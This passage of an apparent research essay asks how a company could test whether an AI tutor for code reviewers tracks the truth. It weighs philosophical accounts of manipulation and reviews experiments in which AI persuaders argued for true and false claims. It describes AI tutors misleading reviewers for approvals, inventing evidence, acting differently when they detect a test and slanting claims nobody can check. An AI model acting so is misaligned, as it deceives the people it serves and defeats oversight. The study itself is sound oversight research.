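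Checking this requires having the tutor teach false claims and seeing how often reviewers believe them. A tutor that can convince reviewers of 95 out of 100 true claims looks excellent, but less so if it can also convince them of 85 out of 100 false ones.

### Nozick's condition

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed the condition in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) as part of a definition of knowledge. A belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge, and Nozick wanted to say what counts as luck. On his account, a person knows something, p, if

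1. p is true,
2. the person believes p,
3. if p were false, the person would not believe it, and
4. if p were true, the person would believe it.

Philosophers now call condition 3 sensitivity. Condition 4, adherence, covers situations where p is still true but other things differ slightly from the real situation. Nozick said that a belief that meets both conditions tracks the truth.

Suppose the reviewer has learned the one-module rule and approves a change that is safe because no other module happens to read the data it alters. The reviewer's belief that the change is safe is true but not sensitive, because the reviewer would still have approved it if another module had read that data. The change would still have stayed inside one module and passed the automatic tests.

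The answer depends on what would have been wrong with the change. If the fault had crashed the program, the tests would have failed and the reviewer would have rejected the change. Nozick's condition gives a single yes or no, because it covers only the situation most like the real one in which the belief is false. A company that handles thousands of changes needs to know how often its reviewers would approve a bad change, whatever the fault.

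Nozick also had to specify that the person uses the same method in both situations. In his example, a grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was well, and she would believe them. She still knows he is well, because she is looking at him, and looking at him would not have convinced her if he were ill.

The reviewer's belief that the tutor is honest can never pass this test, because the reviewer would still hold it if the tutor were deceiving them in a way that nobody could detect. Nozick accepted a similar result about ordinary knowledge. He thought we can know that we have hands without knowing that we are not brains in a vat. Similarly, a reviewer who has opened a file can know what it contains without knowing that the tutor is honest. The company should therefore test the reviewer's beliefs about the code rather than ask the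 reviewer to vouch for the tutor.

### A belief, a lesson or a way of teaching

The company can apply the criterion to a single belief, a lesson, or the tutor's general way of teaching, and the results can differ.

A belief is sensitive if the reviewer would not hold it if it were false. A lesson is sensitive if it would not have convinced the reviewer had its claims been false. For example, a lesson that sends the reviewer to an accurate list of which modules read each table is sensitive, while one that relies on praise is not. A tutor's way of teaching is sensitive if, over many claims, it convinces people of true ones much more often than false ones.

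A tutor might tell a reviewer whatever raises approvals, even though the reviewer always opens the files. The reviewer's beliefs are then sensitive but the tutor's teaching is not, much like the grandmother's belief about her grandson. The opposite can happen when a careful tutor works from an outdated list of shared tables. Its teaching is generally sensitive, but this lesson would have been just as convincing whether or not the list was right.

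Davidson (2023), in *Let’s use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, calls a persuasion technique symmetric if it can persuade people of falsehoods almost as well as truths, and asymmetric if it works much better for truths. Praise is symmetric, while pointing to a record is asymmetric unless the person who points to it also controls what it contains.

A normally reliable sign can become worthless when someone else controls the evidence. In an example by the philosopher Carol Rovane, you always take your umbrella when your housemates take theirs. A prankster removes their umbrellas from the stand, and you infer that your housemates took them, so you take yours. Your habit is sensible, but this time the umbrellas aren't missing because of anything your housemates did. Similarly, passing tests are normally a sign that a change is safe, but if the AI writes both the change and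 its tests, the tests may pass even if the change is unsafe.

### Whether the influencer tracks reasons

Some philosophers of manipulation also use the idea of tracking, but most of them apply it to the person exerting the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Moti Gorin's description of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Gorin's working draft, *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, compares this with honest persuasion. An honest persuader who realises that the argument is unsound will normally stop, even if the listener hasn't noticed and agrees with it. A manipulator has no reason to stop, because the argument is still persuading the listener.

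In one of the draft's examples, Carlos tells his boss that her restructuring of the company was brilliant. He believes it, but he wants her goodwill after a bad performance review and would have said the same if he had thought her incompetent. What he says is true, but his saying it is no evidence for it. Gorin calls this sort of success "normative luck". The speaker who gives two months of good advice to prepare for one enormous lie is similar, since he would stop giving the advice if he learned that his listener would believe the lie anyway.

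Manipulators can fail to track reasons in different ways. Some want people to do things those people have no good reason to do. Others, like Carlos, don't care whether there is a good reason. A doctor who words the statistics to steer a patient toward the best operation does care, but she picks the wording only because it works. Gorin counts her as a paternalistic manipulator. He acknowledges that he has no general account of what makes a process track reasons, so an assessor can learn from his theory what to look for, but not exactly when a tutor has passed.

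The honest persuader suggests a check. Partway through a lesson, the company could give the tutor a record showing that its main claim is false, without showing the reviewer. A tutor whose teaching tracks the facts should correct itself. If it carries on, or drops the claim only when the reviewer questions it, the company has evidence that its teaching doesn't track the facts, which reading the finished lesson would not have revealed. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a tutor may correct itself only because it recognises the test.

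Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, moves the focus from the result to the method. He compares a manipulator to a bullshitter in Harry Frankfurt's sense, someone who speaks without caring whether what they say is true. A manipulator does not care whether the chosen method reveals reasons to the other person, meaning that it helps them recognise and respond to the reasons they have. Emotional displays can do this as well as arguments. Klenk states the idea as two conditions that a non-manipulative influencer must meet:

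1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the person, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. If the influencer had chosen a given method, that method would have revealed reasons to the person.

Klenk thinks it is too demanding to require influencers to care whether the outcome is reasonable for the other person. A marketer can put up a poster listing the real benefits of a medicine without caring about the aims of everyone who walks past. For the same reason, the payments company need not worry if its tutor has no interest in the reviewer's career, but it should worry if the tutor would have chosen a less informative explanation whenever that persuaded better.

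The company could test this by giving the tutor several ways to explain a point, some more informative and some more persuasive. If the tutor chooses the informative explanation only when it is also the most persuasive, it fails Klenk's first condition. Klenk suggests that researchers could use causal models to identify manipulation this way, but he leaves that work to others. Because the test is about which explanation the tutor chooses, the company can run it without deciding whether the tutor has intentions. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* also argues that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has agency.

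Massimo Renzo's 2025 account of manipulation concerns the person influenced, whom the manipulator causes to respond badly to their own reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also covers people who do the right thing for the wrong reason. On this view, a reviewer whom the tutor flatters into approving a safe change can be a victim of manipulation even though the approval was right.

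These accounts suggest that a lesson can fail to depend on the facts if the tutor would teach the same thing whatever the facts were, or if the reviewer would accept the same thing whatever the tutor taught. A trusting pupil of a perfectly honest teacher has sensitive beliefs, because the teacher would not have taught a falsehood. But the company does not know whether its tutor is honest, so it needs to know how well the reviewer would cope with a dishonest one.

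### The two-sided test

In a two-sided test, the tutor teaches true claims in some trials and false ones in others. Researchers have run experiments with this basic design. No established protocol exists for deciding whether a tutor has passed, but a company could adapt the design as follows.

1. Someone other than the tutor collects claims about the code that reviewers cannot already judge with confidence, and works out from the original records which are true.
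2. The assessor matches the true and false claims for topic, length and how plausible they sound. Otherwise reviewers may reject the false ones just because they seem odd.
3. For each lesson, a computer picks a true or false claim at random, and the tutor argues for it. The reviewer does not know which kind it is, and neither does the person running the session.
4. After the lesson, the reviewer accepts or rejects the claim and says how confident they are.
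5. Untaught control judges assess the same claims without a lesson.
6. The assessor compares the results, then tells the reviewers which claims were false so that they don't take them back to work.

The reviewers should agree beforehand to a study in which some lessons are false, which will make them warier than usual. The control judges should hear the same warning, but the test may still make reviewers look harder to mislead than they are.

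The main result is the acceptance gap:

acceptance gap = share of true claims accepted − share of false claims accepted.

A gap of 1 means the reviewer accepts every true claim and no false ones. A gap of 0 means the reviewer accepts both kinds equally often, and a negative gap means the reviewer accepts false claims more often than true ones. If a lesson raises the acceptance rates for true and false claims by the same amount, the gap stays the same. When there are equal numbers of true and false claims, the share of correct verdicts is (1 + gap)/2.

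In this invented example, each group of reviewers judges 100 true claims and 100 false ones.

| Reviewers | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Acceptance gap | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untaught | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | 60 per cent |
| Taught by tutor A | 90 | 30 | 0.60 | 75 per cent |
| Taught by tutor B | 95 | 85 | 0.10 | 53 per cent |

Tutor B's reviewers agree with their tutor most often but learn the least. They accept 180 of the 200 claims, compared with 120 for tutor A's reviewers, but they are right only 55 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent. The company would have chosen B if it had tested only true claims.

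Ordinary use could also hide the problem. Suppose 90 per cent of the claims that come up at work are true. About 91 per cent of the claims that B's reviewers accept will then be true, only one percentage point more than if they accepted every claim.

### How much the numbers can show

B's reviewers have a smaller gap than the untaught ones, 0.10 against 0.20, so B seems to have made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. But the difference could be due to chance. If the two groups are separate samples and each answer is independent, the variance of the change is the sum of p(1 − p)/100 over the four acceptance rates:

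(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.15)/100 = 0.00655.

The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.08. The change of −0.10 is only a little larger, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to +0.06. We therefore cannot conclude from this sample that B damaged the reviewers' ability to tell true claims from false ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop of this size, the company would need about 510 claims of each kind in each group. It would need more if the same few reviewers supplied all the answers, since one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

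Tutor A's improvement of 0.40 is more than four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

The sample clearly shows that B made reviewers accept more false claims. The share of false claims they accepted rose from 40 to 85 per cent, a change of more than seven standard errors. A company that fears wrong approvals far more than wrong rejections already has enough evidence to reject B.

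The choice of measure also affects the comparison. Psychologists often use d′ ("d-prime"), which is the difference between the two acceptance rates after each is converted to a position on a normal curve. The untaught reviewers score 0.51, tutor B's score 0.61 and tutor A's score 1.81. By this measure, B's reviewers are slightly better than the untaught ones at telling the claims apart, though they are also much more willing to accept claims. The acceptance gap is easier to connect to mistakes, while d′ is meant to separate skill from willingness to accept. The company should report both acceptance rates so that readers can calculate either measure.

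A large gap does not guarantee better decisions either. In the Bayesian persuasion example, the tutor that chose a test to win approvals would raise the gap from 0 to 0.57 without changing the number of correct verdicts, because most of the changes were unsafe. The company therefore has to combine the two acceptance rates with the share of true claims it expects at work and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

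### Claims that could not have been false

The number 7,919 is necessarily prime, so there is no possible situation in which it is not prime and the reviewer believes that it is. On the usual logic of counterfactual conditionals, the reviewer's belief is therefore automatically sensitive, even if the tutor won the reviewer over with flattery.

The problem extends beyond arithmetic to software review. Whether a program can ever produce a negative balance follows from its text and the rules of the programming language, so many of the claims that matter to a reviewer are necessarily true or necessarily false.

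For necessary truths, Nozick dropped sensitivity and relied on adherence, the requirement that the person would still believe the claim in slightly different circumstances. Adherence does not help with a persuasive tutor, because a pupil who believes whatever the tutor says will keep believing the claim. Klenk meets a similar difficulty with Mr Spock, whom you can influence only by written proofs. Proofs always reveal reasons to Spock, so they always meet Klenk's first condition, yet Klenk thinks you could still manipulate him. Klenk adds the second condition to deal with this, but it is hard to see how it helps, because a proof meets that one too.

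A better solution is to replace sensitivity with reliability over similar claims. The assessor measures how often the same kind of lesson convinces people that a non-prime number, such as 7,921 (89 × 89), is prime, instead of imagining that 7,919 is not prime. The two-sided test already does this, because its false claims are different claims, not the true claims imagined to be false.

The assessor then has to decide which claims are similar, which philosophers call the generality problem. Suppose a tutor's reviewers have an acceptance gap of 0.80 for claims about single functions and 0.10 for claims about how modules interact. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the overall gap is 0.45, which describes neither kind of claim. The company should test reviewers on the claims they will judge at work and report difficult kinds separately. It should make these choices before seeing the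 results, because the tutor's developer could otherwise pick the grouping that makes the tutor look best.

### A tutor told to argue for falsehoods

In the test, the tutor argues for false claims because the assessor told it to, which nobody does in real use. A tutor trained to be honest may argue for falsehoods so weakly that reviewers aren't persuaded, which would make the gap look too large. Or the tutor may be honest at work but very good at deceiving when asked. The test would then show a tiny gap, although nearly everything reviewers learned from the tutor at work would be true.

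The test measures the reviewer's ability to resist a misleading lesson, which the company wants to know because it cannot be sure it can trust the tutor. Finding out how the tutor behaves when left to itself requires a different design.

The company can test this with software because it can change the facts. It prepares two copies of the code, identical except that a second module reads the refund table in one of them, which makes the claim "nothing else reads the refund table" false for that copy. The tutor studies one copy, keeps its usual instructions and its usual reward for approvals, and teaches a reviewer whatever it chooses. If reviewers come away believing the claim equally often whichever copy the tutor studied, the teaching is insensitive to that fact. This is close to testing Nozick's condition directly, and it covers the tutor and the reviewer together.

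Davidson describes a related way to test an AI's stated reason for writing code a certain way. Someone runs another copy of the AI from the same starting point on a version of the codebase where the reason no longer applies. If the AI still writes the same code, that reason was probably not the real one. The company could do the same with a tutor's choice of examples. If the tutor says it left out a failure because a later repair made it irrelevant, the company can remove the repair, rerun the tutor, and see whether the lesson now includes the failure.

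The altered copy has to look natural, because a tutor might detect the test from a strange new dependency. The company can make this less likely by restoring real faults that programmers fixed years ago, which would also show how reviewers cope with mistakes that people make.

### Claims that only the tutor can check

A two-sided test needs known answers, so it covers only claims that somebody can check. A capable tutor may learn which claims those are, and it could teach honestly about them while slanting its lessons about the rest. It could do this without planning to, because if training penalised only the false claims that people caught, the tutor was under no pressure to be accurate about claims that nobody could check.

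When claims are hard but not impossible to check, auditors can check a random sample of ordinary lessons, so that the tutor can't predict which ones will be audited. If the tutor misleads in 2 per cent of its lessons, a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one misleading lesson, though the auditors may not recognise it.

Waiting to see which changes fail also supplies some answers, but too late to prevent the failures.

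Random checks do not help with claims that only the tutor can check, and the tutor can predict that these claims will never be used against it. The company can look for clues, such as a tutor that becomes vaguer or more insistent as claims get harder to verify, but these are weak evidence because hard claims may call for different teaching. A large gap on checkable claims is good evidence about uncheckable ones only if the tutor treats both the same way, which the test cannot show.

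### Questions with no answer key

In a comment on Davidson's post, Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy, asked whether methods of this kind work for philosophical topics. We have no list of philosophical statements that we can be very sure are true or false, and we don't clearly understand which arguments are good and which are manipulative. Some ways of misleading people might also be peculiar to philosophy, and nobody would find them by testing other subjects.

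Lukas Finnveden replied that testing on questions with known answers may still be one of the few ways to do better than having AI imitate human reasoning. People could find habits of thought that work well on questions with feedback and apply them to questions without it. He compared this to imitative generalisation and suggested that much of our ability to do philosophy arose similarly, since evolution selected our ancestors for success at practical tasks. Wei Dai thought this could help, but found it plausible that philosophical reasoning partly involves a different kind of thinking, which practice on factual questions would not capture.

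Neither of them offered an experiment to settle the matter. The payments company faces a similar problem. It can test whether a reviewer knows which modules share data, but no record shows how many failed payments to accept in exchange for a faster release. A reviewer who has learned to spot selective examples in lessons about code might well spot them in a lesson about acceptable risk. The company could not confirm this by measuring an acceptance gap, because it could not sort the claims about risk into true and false.

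### Tricked into a true belief

Even when the right answer is known, a judge can be tricked into reaching it. Tarsney rejects standards based on truth or evidence for this reason. Such a standard would allow, and might even require, an AI to hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people form the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. It would also allow an AI to exaggerate the short-term health benefits of exercise to make people less short-sighted.

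The two-sided test catches some tricks of this kind. When the assessor chooses which claims the tutor argues for, a trick that works equally well for falsehoods produces a small gap. But a tutor that uses tricks only for true claims would pass the test that uses altered copies of the code. Reviewers would believe the right thing about each copy, and would have believed otherwise had the facts been different, but only because the tutor chose not to use its tricks for false claims.

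Breakey (2023) discusses a milder case, in which Anna gives Bob accurate, relevant reasons for a conclusion she thinks is true but withholds some facts because she expects them to mislead him. Breakey argues that this is rational manipulation, even though Bob may seem to have no complaint. Teachers constantly do the same thing when they save an exception for a later lesson, so an assessor who failed every tutor who did it would end up failing all tutors.

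Some of these cases matter to the company in practice, because a reviewer who learns a true belief for a false reason can make mistakes on new cases. Suppose the tutor knows that changes to the refund table are dangerous because other modules read it. It tells the reviewer instead that such changes slow the system down, a reason it chooses because programmers dislike slow systems. The reviewer correctly rejects the next change to the refund table, but later mistakenly approves a fast change to a different shared table. So the company should test reviewers on cases where the taught reason and the real reason lead to different verdicts, and ask them about related facts that the tutor may have hidden.

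Tarsney's worry about letting developers or regulators decide what people should believe also applies to whoever writes the answer key. He adds that when the answer is uncontroversial, there is usually no need to trick anyone into believing it. This is a serious objection to a truth-based standard for political messages, but a much weaker one when the question is whether a second module reads the refund table, which anyone with access to the code can check.

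## What experiments with AI-instructed judges have found

Several research groups have had AI systems argue for true claims in some trials and false ones in others, as the two-sided test requires. Most of these groups were studying persuasion or debate, and none was trying to certify a tutor. Their results still indicate how well people resist a misleading AI and whether they are easier to convince of true claims than false ones.

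### Advisers who have read the story

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to scalable oversight, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI had read. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. In the version called consultancy, an AI adviser argued for one answer, which was right in half of the trials. In debate, two copies of an AI argued for opposite answers. The AIs could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

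In the final test, trained human judges gave 953 verdicts. They were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with one adviser and 88 per cent with a debate. When true and false claims are equally common, 78 per cent accuracy means an acceptance gap of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for unaided judges. So the judges learned something about the stories even from an adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

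The genuine quotations probably explain much of this. In a separate test with a language model as judge, accuracy fell when the AIs could only argue. It was highest when they could only quote, because explanations in their own words helped the AIs defending wrong answers. Human judges who answered wrongly with a single adviser had most often failed to get it to produce the quotations that would have exposed it. The payments company's reviewer is in a similar position if the tutor never mentions shared data.

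Khan and colleagues also made the AIs more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and having another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges more accurate in debates. Judges with a single adviser became less accurate, because advisers defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. The researchers suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. A developer who rewards a tutor for approvals applies similar pressure to persuade. But the judges in this part of the study were language models, so the trend may not hold for people.

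Jones and Bergen (2024), in their review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, take the higher accuracy after debates as a sign that the debate format favours truth. That seems fair for debate, where an opponent can point out what the other side left out, but a judge with one tutor has no such opponent. Khan and colleagues add that their AIs' only advantage over the judges was having read the story. A system that also reasoned better than its judge might be harder to supervise. The team also doubts that the results apply where an AI cannot back its claims with evidence the judge can verify.

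A later experiment, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), used subjective questions. The researchers first measured which side each model favoured, then had models argue in debates and as single advisers. Models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they favoured. If this holds more widely, a tutor that knows it is teaching a falsehood may be somewhat less convincing. But these questions had no right answers, so the result is about sincerity, not truth. A tutor that sincerely accepted the one-module rule would have the same advantage when teaching it.

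### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested persuaders who had no verified quotations to offer. They paid 888 quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

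A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 used questions about finance and conspiracy theories instead of forecasts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its last column is a simple average, an estimate of how well people would do with a partner who argued for the right answer half the time.

| Persuader | Quiz takers alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
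|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70.2 | 78.0 | 62.4 | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3 | 83.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 |

Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did when it argued for right answers, and hurt their accuracy more when it argued for wrong ones. On average, people did no better with any of these partners than alone. In the story experiment, by contrast, a single adviser raised accuracy by 18 points. The tasks differ in many ways, but a likely reason for the different results is that the story judges could rely on quotations the adviser could not fake.

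Liu and colleagues also measured how often people chose the answer their partner was pushing. With Claude they did so for 88.6 per cent of right answers and 45.7 per cent of wrong ones, an acceptance gap of 0.43. With human persuaders the rates were 85.1 and 35.4 per cent, a gap of 0.50. (On a question with two answers, the first figure for each persuader should equal the accuracy in the table, but it is several points higher, so small differences between these gaps mean little.)

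Quiz takers became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. Claude's success at persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with right answers did not fall significantly. When people remained at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they went on to follow Claude 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. This suggests that people learned to distrust Claude after catching it in a falsehood, which they could do only on questions where they already knew the answer.

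### Conspiracy theories, argued both ways

Earlier research had shown that a conversation with an AI could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, but not whether the AI could increase it just as effectively. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested persuasion in both directions in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then discussed it with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

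The table shows how many points belief moved in the direction the AI was arguing.

| AI system | AI argues for the theory | AI argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

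In the first two experiments, the researchers found no significant difference between the two directions. The three newer models in the table moved people further, by an average of about 20 points in either direction. Every one of these systems except the one told to be accurate was allowed to invent evidence.

Truth did have an advantage in some respects. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one moved only 7 per cent that far. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points when the AI argued against it, but rose by at most 8.8 points with any model when the AI argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading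 falsehoods can damage their reputation. A reviewer who has to sign an approval might be more careful for the same reason, but these experiments did not test approval decisions.

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but left it about as good as before at arguing against them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not try to, and often argued against the theory instead. When it did promote one, it still had 64 per cent of the standard model's effect, although only 5.9 per cent of its supporting claims were clearly false, down from 22.8 per cent. It misled people largely with true statements, chosen or arranged to suggest a false conclusion.

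Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against conspiracy theories or refused when the researchers told it to promote them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a system that favours the truth even when told not to. This is reassuring for a company that can verify that its tutor is such a system, but it is little evidence of how well people would resist a tutor that isn't.

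### What changed people's minds

These experiments mostly concern the sensitivity criterion. To apply the bypass criterion, we need to know whether people were responding to reasons or to something else.

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of an AI's verdict from that of its explanation. Their 1,192 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI and could change their answer. The AI was deceptive about half the time. Some participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE", while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3. The main results come from the 589 people who rated news headlines.

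A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the explanation by a further 0.72. So people responded to the AI's stated reasons and did not merely defer to its verdict.

People also paid some attention to whether those reasons made sense. A deceptive explanation for a false headline was 0.35 points less convincing if its conclusion did not follow from its premises. (One sentence in the preprint is worded the opposite way, but the coefficient is negative and the rest of the text is consistent with it.) This supports Gorin's view that someone can mislead people by giving them reasons.

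Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected from the deceptive feedback. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. The team measured only people's own estimates of their knowledge, so real experts might do better. Still, the payments company should not assume that an experienced programmer is hard to mislead.

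Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, both in their preprint and in the conference version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025). In the preprint, deceptive explanations moved ratings 0.40 points further than honest ones did on true headlines and 0.29 points further on false ones. The team had not planned this comparison, and it may be misleading. Someone who gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. If most people started on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations would produce larger changes even if they were no more convincing.

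The amount an AI says may matter more than how well it argues. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, the persuader argued for a position on British policy. The AIs moved people about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated subject. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. Professional fundraisers moved people 6.9 points.

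In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

The AIs wrote 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AIs to the debaters' length and speed, the AIs no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. These are correlations between group averages, so they do not prove that each extra claim changes minds, but they suggest that false claims contributed to persuasion as well as true ones.

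A company could therefore limit how much its tutor writes and how fast. This would probably weaken a misleading lesson, but it might weaken a good one too. Participants rated the restricted AIs almost 12 points lower on how much they had learned, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether the limit made people better at telling true claims from false ones.

Researchers agree less about which features of language matter. Liu and colleagues traced part of Claude's success to words that express total certainty, such as "completely". Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AIs used fewer such words than people did, and that adjusting for this difference did not reduce the AIs' advantage. An assessor who looked for signs of persuasion identified in one model could easily miss how another persuades.

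### What people thought of the AI afterwards

The weakest form of the endorsement criterion asks whether people approve of a lesson after it ends. In four experiments by Costello and colleagues, high ratings did not show that the AI had been honest. In the first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it had promoted a conspiracy theory and 3.84 when it had argued against one. They also said they had heard more new information from the AI that promoted the theory, and their trust in AI rose more. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. In the paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments, the AI arguing against conspiracy theories received higher ratings, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's discussion.

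Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims also contributed as much as accurate ones to people's sense of having learned a lot. A reviewer's report of having learned a lot is therefore poor evidence that a lesson was accurate.

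Costello and colleagues came closer to testing informed endorsement. They told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have used false information, then had a second AI correct its false claims. One person, who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behaviour, rated the idea at 49. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o offered invented evidence, then dropped to 10 after the correction. Across the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

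This seems to show that people drop a belief when they learn how they came to hold it. However, the correction was another conversation with a persuasive AI, so people may have followed whichever AI spoke last. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a conspiracy theory also received a correction but did not return to their earlier belief, which counts against this explanation. But the second AI had instructions to rebut false claims, and it would have found fewer of them in most of those conversations. The experiments did not meet Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, under which people would have the original records and time to study them.

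We also can't infer much from whether changes in opinion last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months and found that the AIs' effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The drop does not show why people changed their minds, and the effect might last longer if they spoke to the AI every week, as a reviewer with an AI tutor would.

### Chess grandmasters as pupils

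Chess provides an example of successful teaching. The AI system AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human instruction, and became better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract concepts from AlphaZero that seem to go beyond existing human knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four became better at solving such positions.

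This chess study is closer to what the payments company wants than any of the persuasion experiments. The grandmasters were already experts, AlphaZero knew more than they did, and they were tested on solving problems rather than on agreeing with a claim. Chess also has an outside standard, because a bad idea eventually loses games however appealing it sounds. If AlphaZero supplied the solutions to the positions, a higher score shows only that the grandmasters had learned to choose its moves, but there is good reason to want that because its moves win games.

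However, the study provides little evidence about manipulation. AlphaZero earned its reward by winning games, so it had no incentive to make people believe anything. The researchers also did the teaching themselves. Nobody tried to teach the grandmasters a false concept, so we don't know whether they would have noticed one. Only four grandmasters took part, so practice or chance could also explain some of the improvement.

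### Whether truth has an advantage

In the quiz, people accepted 88.6 per cent of the right answers that Claude argued for and only 45.7 per cent of the wrong ones. Some of this apparent advantage of right answers must come from what people already knew, since those working alone chose the right answer 70 per cent of the time.

Different ways of measuring Claude's influence give different results. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones, so by this measure it was slightly more effective when arguing for wrong answers. But people alone got only 29.8% of answers wrong, which left fewer wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil. On balance, Claude corrected about 41% of the wrong answers and spoiled about 22% of the right ones. Measured this way, it was nearly twice as easy to correct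 people as to mislead them.

A third comparison uses the odds of a right answer. People alone gave about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one. This roughly doubled to 4.7 when Claude argued for the right answer and halved to 1.2 when it argued for the wrong one. By this measure, Claude's arguments had almost the same force in both directions, and people did better when it argued for the right answer because they started with some knowledge of their own.

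This matters for a reviewer who knows almost nothing about the code and, working alone, would do no better than chance. If the tutor could double the odds of whichever answer it argued for, the reviewer would accept about 67 per cent of true claims and 67 per cent of false ones, and the acceptance gap would be close to zero. The calculation assumes that the tutor would have the same influence on someone who knows less, which nobody has shown. But in the conspiracy experiments, which recruited undecided people, persuasion worked about equally well in both directions unless the model itself favoured accurate claims.

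In these experiments, judges were most likely to reach the correct answer when they had some relevant knowledge, could see evidence that the AI could not fake, or heard from an opponent. They also did better when the AI was reluctant to mislead. As the capability gap widens, a judge is less likely to know enough to object and may have less evidence it can understand. A company can supply evidence and an opponent itself, but its AI tutor's reluctance to mislead depends on training that the company may not control.

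It is less clear whether the advantage shrinks as persuaders improve. In the story experiment, making a single adviser more persuasive made language-model judges less accurate. In the quiz, replacing a human persuader with Claude increased acceptance by 3.5 points for right answers and 10.3 for wrong ones. However, people already accepted most of the right answers, which left less room for an increase. Measured in odds, human persuaders had less effect than Claude, but their effect was just as evenly balanced between right and wrong answers, so there was little advantage for a better persuader to remove. DeepSeek was more effective with wrong answers than with right ones, but some of its questions were different.

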